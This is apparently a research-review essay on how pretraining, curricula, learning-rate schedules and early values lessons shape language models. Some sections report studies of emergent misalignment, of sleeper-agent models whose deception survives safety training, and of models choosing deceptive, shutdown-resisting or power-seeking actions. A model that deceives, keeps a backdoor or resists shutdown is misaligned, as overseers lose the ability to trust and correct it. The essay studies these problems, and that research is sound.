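The early fall was faster in larger Qwen models (among sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, that had been trained on more text (among versions trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). More pretraining may therefore make later training easier to reverse, which would fit the cramming critique. But this evidence covers only three sizes and three snapshots, and Ji and colleagues leave measuring the effect of size to future work.

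If the ratio of post-training to pretraining data matters as proposed, behaviour from the heavier post-training of recent models should be harder to undo, and behaviour learned during pretraining should be the hardest. Later fine-tuning can also weaken a released model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

### Can a model have too much pretraining?

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether more pretraining makes a model fragile. They took snapshots that OLMo-1B's makers had released from throughout its pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions.

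Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it did about as well as a version that had stopped at 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pretraining brought no lasting benefit. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the drops were small.

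They attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. To test this, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Up to a point, the benefit of more pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but after that, further pretraining made the noisy models worse.

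Fine-tuning had a similar effect when the researchers kept the learning rate fixed. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

A simplified network, in which the mathematics is tractable, shows how this can happen. The network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. When it learns a pattern of strength σ, its loss after noise changes by

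change in loss after noise ≥ σ × (2dγ² − σ)

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. For a strong pattern, with σ = 2, the formula allows the loss to fall by as much as 3. For a weak one, with σ = 0.1, the loss after noise rises by at least 0.04, even though learning the pattern improves the undisturbed network slightly. Each new pattern gives the noise something more to spoil, and the late, weak patterns aren't worth the added risk.

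This fragility differs from the kind Ji and colleagues describe. They found that a model easily loses what post-training added, whereas Springer and colleagues found that post-training damages what pretraining taught. The two accounts also partly conflict. According to the spring analogy, more pretraining data should make pretrained behaviour harder to disturb, but in the OLMo-1B experiments longer pretraining made it easier to disturb.

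#### Larger models

Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is roughly 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model, so the larger models may not have been trained long enough for it to appear.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn new things. Larger models began to lose this ability later, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The paper's forecasts agree with the OLMo results at both sizes, but they come from training on a series of abruptly changing tasks, which is unlike ordinary pretraining.

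#### How pretraining ends

The OLMo-1B snapshots also all came from one training run, in which the learning rate gradually fell. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training to improve the base model. The snapshots that had trained longer therefore also had lower learning rates, and either the longer training or the lower rate could have made them fragile.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute forgetting during fine-tuning more to the falling learning rate in pretraining than to the amount of text. They measured sharpness, or how much a model's predictions change when its parameters shift slightly. SmolLM3's sharpness stayed flat while its learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate began to fall. The amount it forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this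 evidence is correlational, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small-scale experiments, every model finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, but those trained on more text were still more sensitive.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the learning rate's effect directly by pretraining some models without lowering it. The table compares these models' average benchmark scores with the best result from any schedule that lowered the rate.

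| Model | Difference before fine-tuning | Difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |

The models with a constant learning rate were worse as base models but slightly better after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which varied a different pretraining setting, also found that the best base model didn't always become the best fine-tuned one. A developer who chooses between base models by their test scores could therefore pick the more fragile one.

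Developers can also reduce sharpness directly. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small changes to a model:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the parameters move)² × (sharpness in that direction)

Halving the sharpness should therefore halve the forgetting. They used a training method designed to find parameters where small shifts do little harm. It takes about twice as much computing power per step, so in their largest test they used it only for the 50 billion tokens of mid-training, on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

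The resulting base model was slightly worse than an ordinary one, scoring 42.9 against 43.2. But it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less after another and 35% less after a set of instructions. (The paper's accounts of a fourth dataset, about music, conflict.) Watts and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might have a different effect.

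Long pretraining can thus make at least a small model more fragile, which supports part of the cramming critique. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives separate evidence that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning outcomes less stable in language models, although longer pretraining had the opposite effect in small vision models. But the remedies that Yano, Watts and their colleagues tested work without a syllabus, since they don't change the training text or its order.

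### Narrow training with broad effects

A 2025 study by Betley and colleagues suggests that post-training can affect more than style. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without warning the user, and the models then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

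The flawed code was acceptable in one case and a betrayal of the user in the other, so the models seem to have learned more than a way of programming. One explanation is that pretraining text contains both malicious and helpful characters, and training a model on a malicious act makes it more likely to act like the malicious ones in other situations too.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence consistent with this explanation. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read a test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. This activity helped predict how well aligned the model's answer would be after the fine-tuning. The prediction worked with activity from both the pretrained model and the finished assistant, so the pattern of later misbehaviour depended partly on what the model had already learned.

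Fine-tuning also shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, which may be how the change spread. The researchers tried several learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broader harm. They found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

These findings support the idea that post-training draws on what models learned in pretraining. But "thin layer" is misleading, because a small amount of training on one subject changed how the models behaved on many others, though unevenly.

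### Changes that spread and last

Good behaviour can spread beyond its training examples too. It did when Damani and colleagues rewarded models for stating their confidence honestly, and it may have when Shi and colleagues trained models on unanswerable mathematics problems. The new solutions in *ProRL* are also hard to describe as a choice among behaviours the model already had.

Some behaviour added after pretraining also lasts. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues took pretrained models and trained them to behave deceptively. They reported that the models continued to do so after safety training. How well a behaviour lasts therefore seems to depend on what it is and how the model learned it, as well as on the stage of training.

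Behavior that is easy to adjust through training is also easy to correct. Shi and colleagues got a model to start declining questions again by replacing only a tenth of its practice problems. Base models often represent their uncertainty already, so a modest amount of well-targeted training might be enough to make them say "I don't know".

Such a correction might be as easy to reverse as it was to make. If a developer teaches a model to admit uncertainty and then trains it on something else, such as mathematics problems that always have an answer, the developer would need to test whether the model still admits uncertainty.

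## Does teaching in order, from easy to hard, make better models?

Lamentillo's main remedy, a syllabus of tasks that grow harder, is an old idea in machine learning, where researchers call it a curriculum. In *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences, some with clauses inside other clauses, from an invented grammar. The network failed when he trained it on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the full range from the start when he limited its memory to a few words at first and then extended it.

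Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) ran similar experiments and came to the opposite conclusion. Their networks learned well from the full language, and starting with simple sentences tended to hinder their learning.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the method its name in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They suggested that easy examples present a smoother version of the problem, which guides a network towards a good solution it might otherwise miss. In their experiments, a network classified shapes better if it started with regular ones such as squares and circles. A small language model also did better when its vocabulary grew in steps from the 5,000 most common words to 20,000.

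### How to build a curriculum

A developer first has to decide what counts as difficult. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, compared six measures that a computer can calculate for any document:

- how far the text shrinks when compressed
- how varied its vocabulary is
- how easy it is to read, by a standard formula
- how long it is
- how many tokens it needs per word
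- how surprising another language model finds it (its perplexity)

Singh, Band and Adeli (2026) describe a school-like alternative in *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining*. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort 20,000 documents into high-school, undergraduate and graduate levels, then trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest.

Next comes a pacing rule, which determines how much text the model reads at each level. Suppose a developer has three levels and a budget of 30 billion tokens. The pacing rules that Zhang and colleagues tested would divide the budget like this:

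| Pacing rule | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (equal shares) | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Quadratic (4 : 9 : 16) | 4.1 billion | 9.3 billion | 16.6 billion |
| Inverse quadratic (9 : 4 : 1) | 19.3 billion | 8.6 billion | 2.1 billion |

The developer must also choose how strictly to order the documents. Under strict order, the model trains on every document once, from easiest to hardest. With pacing, the levels stay in order, but the documents within each level are shuffled. An interleaved curriculum goes through all the levels repeatedly. With ten cycles, the model would train on 1 billion easy tokens, 1 billion medium and 1 billion hard, then return to easy text. Singh and colleagues instead change the proportions gradually, so a late stage might still contain some high-school text. Interleaving and gradual mixing both revisit earlier material, which should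 reduce the overwriting that Zucchet and colleagues saw when new material replaced the old.

Unequal shares of easy and hard text make it harder to test the effect of order. The quadratic rule gives the model 66% more hard text than the linear one, so if it beats shuffled text with equal shares of each difficulty, the improvement may come from the mix of text rather than its order.

### Faster at first, slightly better at the end

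Zhang and colleagues trained over 200 models. Most had half a billion parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. They scored each model by its average accuracy on eight benchmarks of common sense, language understanding, reading and science knowledge.

With strict easy-to-hard ordering, five of the six difficulty measures produced models that beat the shuffled baseline for about the first 4 billion tokens, but most of the advantage had gone by the end of training. Sorting by vocabulary held up best, with a peak score 1.8% above the baseline's. Sorting by perplexity helped at first but then lost ground, probably because the text that a language model predicts worst, which came last, includes a lot of junk.

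Pacing gave larger savings. With linear pacing by compression, a model matched the baseline's best score in 39.5% fewer training steps. Zhang and colleagues put the overall saving at 18–45%, although the figures near 45% are for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. Quadratic pacing by reading ease finished 1.6% ahead of the baseline. Interleaving worked consistently only with compression and length. It gave a 2.2% higher score with compression, but with vocabulary it did worse than shuffling for part of training.

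The best results came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. A model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary, then another 10 billion in random order, finished as much as 3.5% ahead of a model trained on shuffled text throughout. The shuffled model never passed the level the other had reached with half the data. The benefit also appeared in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and was about 3.1% in a run of 100 billion tokens. A warm-up on fewer people similarly helped Zucchet and colleagues' small model, though its early material was less varied rather than easier.

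Some of the gain came from the selection of text, and some came from its order. Zhang and colleagues took the text that three of the ordered models had read before their peak, shuffled it, and trained new models on it. The new models beat the baseline but not the ordered models. The researchers didn't run this check on quadratic pacing, where the difference in content should matter most.

With so many combinations of measure and strategy, a few would look good by luck, especially when each model is compared at its best point in training. The researchers ran the baseline and six of the most successful settings twice more, and the advantages held on average. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern, but the gains are only a few per cent.

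### Longer training and larger models

Ten billion tokens is a small amount of pretraining data. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, plus a few runs with 1 billion parameters. They changed only the order of the text samples, sorting them by the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or the variety of verbs.

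They measured how steadily the models trained as well as how well they scored. One of their measures is the gradient noise scale:

noise scale = (variance of the adjustments from different batches) ÷ (size of the average adjustment)²

If this is high, successive batches of text push the parameters in conflicting directions. For models with 14 to 70 million parameters, it was often higher with shuffled text than with sorted text.

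Shuffling also hurt models of up to 160 million parameters late in training. These models have a narrow final layer, which must turn a small internal state into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. This layer came to rely heavily on a few dominant patterns, and the models' loss got worse. Training on sorted text largely prevented this. The problem did not show up at 10 to 60 billion tokens, so short experiments would have missed it.

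By 410 million parameters the differences had narrowed, and at 1 billion they were small enough that Elgaar and Amiri don't claim a lasting advantage. Zhang and colleagues saw gains at 1 and 3 billion parameters, but with much shorter training runs and different measures of difficulty. Neither team tested a model near the size of a leading chatbot.

Even in the small models, order had mixed effects. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of "wh-" question by about 9 percentage points on average, but didn't help at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb order in a small model removed most of the accuracy advantage, which is evidence that the direction of the sorting matters.

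The frequency curriculum began with rare words, which a schoolteacher would find strange, because text full of them, such as computer code, tended to be easier for a model to predict. Singh and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, put code repositories in the graduate tier. A curriculum for models therefore can't simply copy one for children, and two reasonable measures of difficulty may put the same page at opposite ends of the curriculum.

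Sorting also changed when the model trained on each source. In the frequency curriculum, code and programming forums came early, medical abstracts around the middle, and general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore say they can't separate the effects of difficulty and subject.

They also looked for signs that a curriculum leads a model through different stages of development. A statistical analysis of the smallest models' parameters found the same five phases regardless of the order of the text. The curricula changed how long a model spent in each phase and which text it was trained on during that phase.

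### Starting small

The BabyLM competition, first held in 2023, tests how well models learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants may train on 10 million or 100 million words, and a child hears fewer than 100 million by about age 13. If an easy-to-hard order mattered as much for networks as it seems to for students, the effect should have appeared in the competition's results.

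Many entrants in the first round tried curricula. Alex Warstadt and the other organisers reported that most of these attempts failed, though some produced modest improvements. The strongest entries gained more from changes to the network's design. In the second round, in 2024, the winning approach combined predicting words from only the words to their left with predicting them from the words on both sides. The organisers also found that scores rose strongly with computing power, so small gains from ordering are hard to identify unless entrants hold computing power constant. A third round, in 2025, added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with another model, which is closer to Lamentillo's picture of a child guided by others than sorting a fixed collection is.

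Singh and colleagues revived Elman's second method, in which the learner starts small. Their model of about 1.2 billion parameters began with 8 layers and grew to 16 in four stages, while the text became more advanced. When they added layers, they first trained only the new ones, to protect what the old ones had learned. With the same amount of computation as ordinary training on 20 billion tokens, the growing model scored 3.9% higher on average across the benchmarks. Growing the network without ordering the text worked about as well as ordinary training, or worse.

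That combination is promising, but a shallow network takes less compute to train, so the growing model could process more tokens, some of them repeats, with the same total compute. Part of the gain could come from the extra tokens.

### Why good data placed last may go to waste

Developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining, partly because models forget older material. But they also lower the learning rate towards the end, which conflicts with this practice.

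The conflict follows from the rule for updating a model's parameters:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the current batch of text pushes the parameters. The learning rate therefore acts as a weight on the text, as Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, point out. In their standard setup, the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001. Other things being equal, a page read at the very end moves the parameters 1/300 as far as it would have at the peak. (Modern training methods adjust the gradient too, so the relation isn't exact.)

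Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, sorted from low to high quality. With a constant learning rate, these models clearly outperformed models trained on shuffled text. When the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does, most of the advantage disappeared, and the steeper the fall, the smaller the remaining advantage.

Every batch contains noise as well as useful information, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces the effect of that noise. Keeping the rate high loses this benefit. To compensate, Luo and colleagues tried lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak, and also tried keeping it constant and averaging the parameters of the last few saved versions of the model, so that their random errors partly cancel. Combining moderate decay with averaging gave an average benchmark score 1.64% higher than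 shuffled text with standard decay.

Averaging weights may not fully replace lowering the learning rate in other settings. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaging consistently did worse on a suite of other machine-learning tasks, though that comparison didn't involve sorted text.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the best order for training data can depend on how the learning rate changes. In more than 250 runs, the researchers continued training models on web text and a fixed amount of mathematical text, and varied when they introduced the mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout, the models predicted mathematical text better if it was introduced early, mixed with web text. When the rate stayed constant, they did best with all the mathematics at the end. The best arrangement in all 19 sets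 of tests kept the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowered it only during the last 10–40% of the remaining training.

In full pretraining runs, the best order also seems to depend on the learning-rate schedule. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but a slightly lower score when the rate had been falling gradually all along. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) found that with some schedules, high-quality data works best well before the end of training.

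An experiment may therefore find no benefit from a curriculum because it used an unsuitable learning rate. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rate throughout, the condition under which Luo and colleagues found ordering most useful, so their gains might shrink under the schedules that developers normally use. Yano and colleagues found that models trained without a steep fall in the learning rate did slightly better after fine-tuning, which is a separate reason to avoid one.

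### Developers already teach in stages

Large developers already divide pretraining into stages, although the column contrasts giant pretraining with a staged education. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes three stages for a model with 250 billion parameters. The first uses 10 trillion tokens. The second raises the quality threshold and trains the model again on the best 1 trillion of them. The third raises the threshold further, adds long documents and material on reasoning and tool use, and uses another 865 billion tokens.

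The model's average score on more than 50 evaluations rose and then stalled in the first stage, rose again in the second, and dipped slightly in the third. Upstage attributes the dip to the change in the data. Averaging four saved versions of the model gave the highest score. The second rise may have come from the order of the data, but Upstage had no model of the same size trained on shuffled data for comparison, and the second stage also changed the quality of the text and repeated it.

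*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), from another Korean company, NAVER, gives the contents of four stages:

| Stage | General text | Code | Mathematics | Instructions with responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79.4% | 12.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Second | 61.6% | 20.1% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| Third | 59.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Fourth | 17.0% | 25.2% | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The longest passages the model reads also grow, from about 4,000 tokens in the first stage to 32,000 in the third. NAVER describes the training as "progressively more demanding", which resembles Lamentillo's syllabus. By the last stage, nearly a third of the text consists of instructions and responses, so pretraining now overlaps with learning to be an assistant. NAVER did lower the learning rate for this carefully chosen material, to no more than about a third of its first-stage level, the kind of conflict Luo and colleagues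 warn about.

#### Quality is not difficulty

Most of this staging sorts text by quality, which is different from difficulty. A badly written advertisement and a good children's encyclopaedia are both easy to read, though only the encyclopaedia is high in quality. Moving from web pages to selected mathematics may make the material both better and harder, so if a model improves afterwards, it is unclear which change helped.

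Upstage and NAVER both define their pretraining stages by number of tokens, and neither describes a test that its model had to pass before starting the next stage. The academic curricula also fix the order beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues list the lack of schedules that adapt to the model's abilities as a limitation of their work. Under Lamentillo's competence checkpoints, moving to the next stage would depend on how well the model performed. For example, a model might stay on undergraduate material until it correctly answered 80% of new questions at that level, with extra practice on the topics it got wrong.

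Such a rule has a clearer rationale in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In the group method that DeepSeek uses, a question teaches the model nothing if its answers are all right or all wrong. With eight attempts and a probability p of success on each, the chance of getting some of both is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is one half, but only 8% when p is 1%. Training on problems that the model has mastered, or that are far beyond its ability, would therefore waste most of the computing power spent on them. The model's success rate can serve as the checkpoint, since it shows which problems are currently worth practising.

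Upstage does something like graded teaching after pretraining. When the model practises office work, the prompts give it a lot of guidance at first and gradually less, so that it must supply more of the expert judgment itself. But this is one part of a much larger training programme, and its separate effect is unknown.

### Could the route shape what a model knows?

Benchmark scores might miss an advantage of good teaching if two models can give the same answers but organise their knowledge differently. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made this argument in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), calling it the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network stores one thing as several disconnected pieces, and entangled if it mixes things that should be separate.

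Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software bred variations of the networks behind them. Over many generations, simple patterns developed into recognisable images such as a skull and a butterfly. The researchers then trained other networks in the conventional way to draw the same images, and their pictures looked nearly identical.

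The networks were very different internally. Changing one parameter in the bred skull network could open and close the mouth without changing the rest of the skull. In the conventionally trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are disorganised in the same way, and that this could limit how well they generalise, create and keep learning.

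If they are right, the separate forward and reverse entries that *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found for a single fact could be an example, but nobody has shown that the same process causes both.

The picture networks are weak evidence about language models. A network that draws one skull has nothing to generalise to, while a language model must handle millions of subjects with shared parameters, which may push it towards better organisation. The two sets of networks also differed in more than the route they took to the final picture. Breeding changed networks at random and could add new parts to them, and visitors may have favoured pictures whose variations looked sensible, which would select for tidy networks. A fair test of the route would use the same training method and material and change only the order.

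Even if the hypothesis were confirmed, it would give limited support to teaching from a syllabus. Picbreeder's visitors followed whatever looked interesting, and nobody set out to produce the skull or planned graded steps toward it. That process is closer to the "luck" in Lamentillo's account of childhood than to her checkpoints.

### Does order reduce bluffing?

Teaching in order is supposed to produce models that give fewer unfounded answers, signal when they are unsure, and stay reliable under pressure. The curriculum experiments described here hardly test this. All eight of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks are multiple choice and give no credit for abstaining. Luo and colleagues measured loss and standard benchmark scores, Singh and colleagues measured text prediction and question answering, and *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* compared losses on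 web and mathematical text. None of these results shows whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Elgaar and Amiri's work on stability measured how smoothly a model trains. They didn't test the finished model's robustness, meaning whether it keeps its answer when a user objects or rewords a question. A model that trained smoothly could still change its answer.

Upstage used twelve teacher models in Solar Open 2's post-training, including one that specialized in abstention. This addresses bluffing directly, but it teaches a particular skill and is unrelated to the order of the pretraining text.

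Miao and Kearns's experiment on when to repeat training examples comes closest to a test, because it counted hallucinations. But its results were mixed, and it changed how often the models saw certain facts without sorting anything by difficulty.

The main benefit claimed for the staged syllabus is therefore untested, and there is reason to doubt that a general easy-to-hard order would produce it. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is short and uses common words, so nearly every measure of difficulty would put it in the first lesson. Such a fact is hard because nothing else in the text helps a model work it out, and a readability formula can't detect that.

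Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost by training two small models on the same text, one with the text ordered from easy to hard and one with it shuffled. They would tune the learning rate separately for each model and give both the same post-training. They could then ask about people who appear in the text and people who don't, compare the models' confidence with their accuracy, and challenge their correct answers. If the ordered model abstained more often on people absent from the text, without getting worse at answering questions about those who appear in it, that would be the first real evidence that ordering helps.

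## Does it help to teach honesty and values from the start?

The curriculum experiments mostly rearranged text without adding lessons to it. Lamentillo also wants honesty to be a core subject, which would require adding lessons about it to the training text. Developers usually leave such lessons for post-training, whose effects can be easy to undo, but several teams have now moved some of them into pretraining.

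### The proposal to raise a model

The fullest statement of the idea comes from Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They compare adding values at the end of training to "putting lipstick on a pig", and propose rewriting the pretraining text in five ways:

- A single "I" observes everything. Before the text of Melville's novel, for example, the model would read "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*. Let's start".
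- Facts arrive as experiences. The "I" might read a biography of a scientist who falsified data and reflect on how one lie required more lies.
- The "I" takes part in conversations. In one sample text, a grandfather says that people will be kind to those who are kind to them, and the "I" agrees.
- Simple material comes before complex material. Lessons on honesty would begin with definitions, continue with historical cases of corruption, and end with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.
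- The text reflects the chosen values from the first token onward.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue the writing of millions of authors, so it can imitate any of them. Aydin and colleagues hope that giving a model a single "I" would tie its knowledge and skills to one set of values, making it hard to use the skills against those values.

The paper reports no experiment, and it lists several difficulties. Nobody knows how to specify a set of values precisely. Companies that buy base models may want neutral ones that they can adapt. There is so much text to rewrite that existing models would have to do it. Aydin and colleagues think this is safe even though such models have weak safeguards, because nobody would be attacking the models while they rewrote the text.

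That answer works less well for honesty about facts. A model can make up a birthday without being attacked, and a new model trained only on the first model's rewritten text would learn the false date as fact.

### Lessons about harmful text

In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried a simpler way to put human preferences into pretraining. They used an automatic score to label text as good or bad, so that a user could later ask the model for good text. According to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), models of around 100 million parameters trained this way produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences in fine-tuning.

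Maini and colleagues worked with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for harmfulness, then had another model rewrite the milder harmful passages with explanations of what was wrong. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then made articles on the ethics of each case, which they called moral education.

All the models then had post-training that included safety examples, and afterwards nearly all of them refused harmful requests. The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary school mathematics:

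| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harm. The researchers also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the model then generated text using a method that avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag, the success rate fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% for a model trained with the tag only in fine-tuning.

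This is good evidence that lessons from pretraining can survive a little unrelated training, but weaker evidence that the models understood the ethics, because the rows of the table also differ in the amount and kind of text. Refusing to help with a crime is a different skill from admitting ignorance. A model can recognise a harmful request from its wording, but "When was Mia Holdner born?" looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

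Maini and colleagues compare their method to the way adults shelter children and then introduce difficult subjects in a classroom. But their models were trained on all the material from the beginning. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested something closer to that comparison. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the lessons at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Before the lessons began, the models were trained only on safe text.

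When text was generated the usual way, the models that started the lessons after 20% or 60% of pretraining were generally the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting immediately was better only with the method that uses the warning tag. Models that started later also got fewer lessons, but more lessons didn't consistently make the models safer, so timing itself seems to matter. This gives some support to the ordered teaching that Aydin and colleagues want, but not to their view that values should be taught from the first token.

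### Stories about well-behaved AI

The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn to expect AI assistants to behave this way, and then do so itself when acting as one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, the researchers added invented news articles, research papers and stories about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text.

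They then asked each model to choose between two actions in situations involving deception, shutdown or power. For one set of questions, the added documents described similar situations. For the other, the researchers had written no matching documents. The table gives the share of choices that went against what the AI's developers would want, before any post-training:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
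|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The training data included, on average, about 2,800 documents on situations similar to each question in the first set, so training came close to covering the questions themselves. The second set is therefore the better test, and the good examples helped there too. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, so they may have had a lot in common.

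The effect survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on examples of misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. It may have had a clearer representation of the bad behaviour, making that behaviour easier to correct, which would fit Maini and colleagues' result with safe-only text.

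Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, and took about a tenth as many added tokens. Without the prompt about being helpful, harmless and honest, models given the late examples made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout. The models with good examples lost 2–4 points on average across tests of general ability. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other subjects.

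### First-person reflections from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of model raising, and three of its authors also co-wrote that proposal. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the model, and had another model use it to comment on web documents. The comments were first-person reflections averaging 53 tokens. The researchers inserted one into each of about a tenth of the documents, after a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies in conversation.

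The larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One version was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another on the same reflections only at the end, a third at both times, and a fourth not at all. All four had the same post-training, which used answers written in the style of the reflections.

In one test, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. Across many such dilemmas, models trained on the reflections from the start prioritized truthfulness and justice, while the others prioritized learning and creativity. The model trained on reflections throughout also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the one trained on them only at the end, which did no better than the ordinary model.

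Starting early didn't help with everything. Reflections at the end of pretraining protected against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) at least as well as reflections throughout.

Minder and colleagues also tested the first-person framing, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. Third-person reflections and plain summaries both did little better than ordinary pretraining on questions about following the constitution. This supports one part of Aydin and colleagues' proposal, although Tice and colleagues got a large effect from documents about AI systems in general.

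The two teams also disagree about late lessons. Tice and colleagues wrote many of their documents to match their test, and such direct instruction might be enough even when it comes late. No lesson in Minder and colleagues' training covered the drug-trial dilemma or others like it, so the model had to apply general principles to them, which may take longer to learn. This explanation is a guess, because the models, lessons and tests all differed.

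#### What later training does to the values

Most of the benefit in the dilemmas disappeared when Minder and colleagues used ordinary example answers in post-training instead of ones that matched the reflections. Still, some of what the model learned in pretraining carried over. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle, the model with early reflections still cited that principle about 21% as often as before, on average, while the ordinary model never cited it.

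They then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of the models did worse on the constitution and dilemma tests, though those with early reflections kept their lead. Every version also became less resistant to harmful requests, whose success rate on one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the chemistry data restored most of what the models had lost. Values from early pretraining thus lasted better than refusals, but both needed refresher training.

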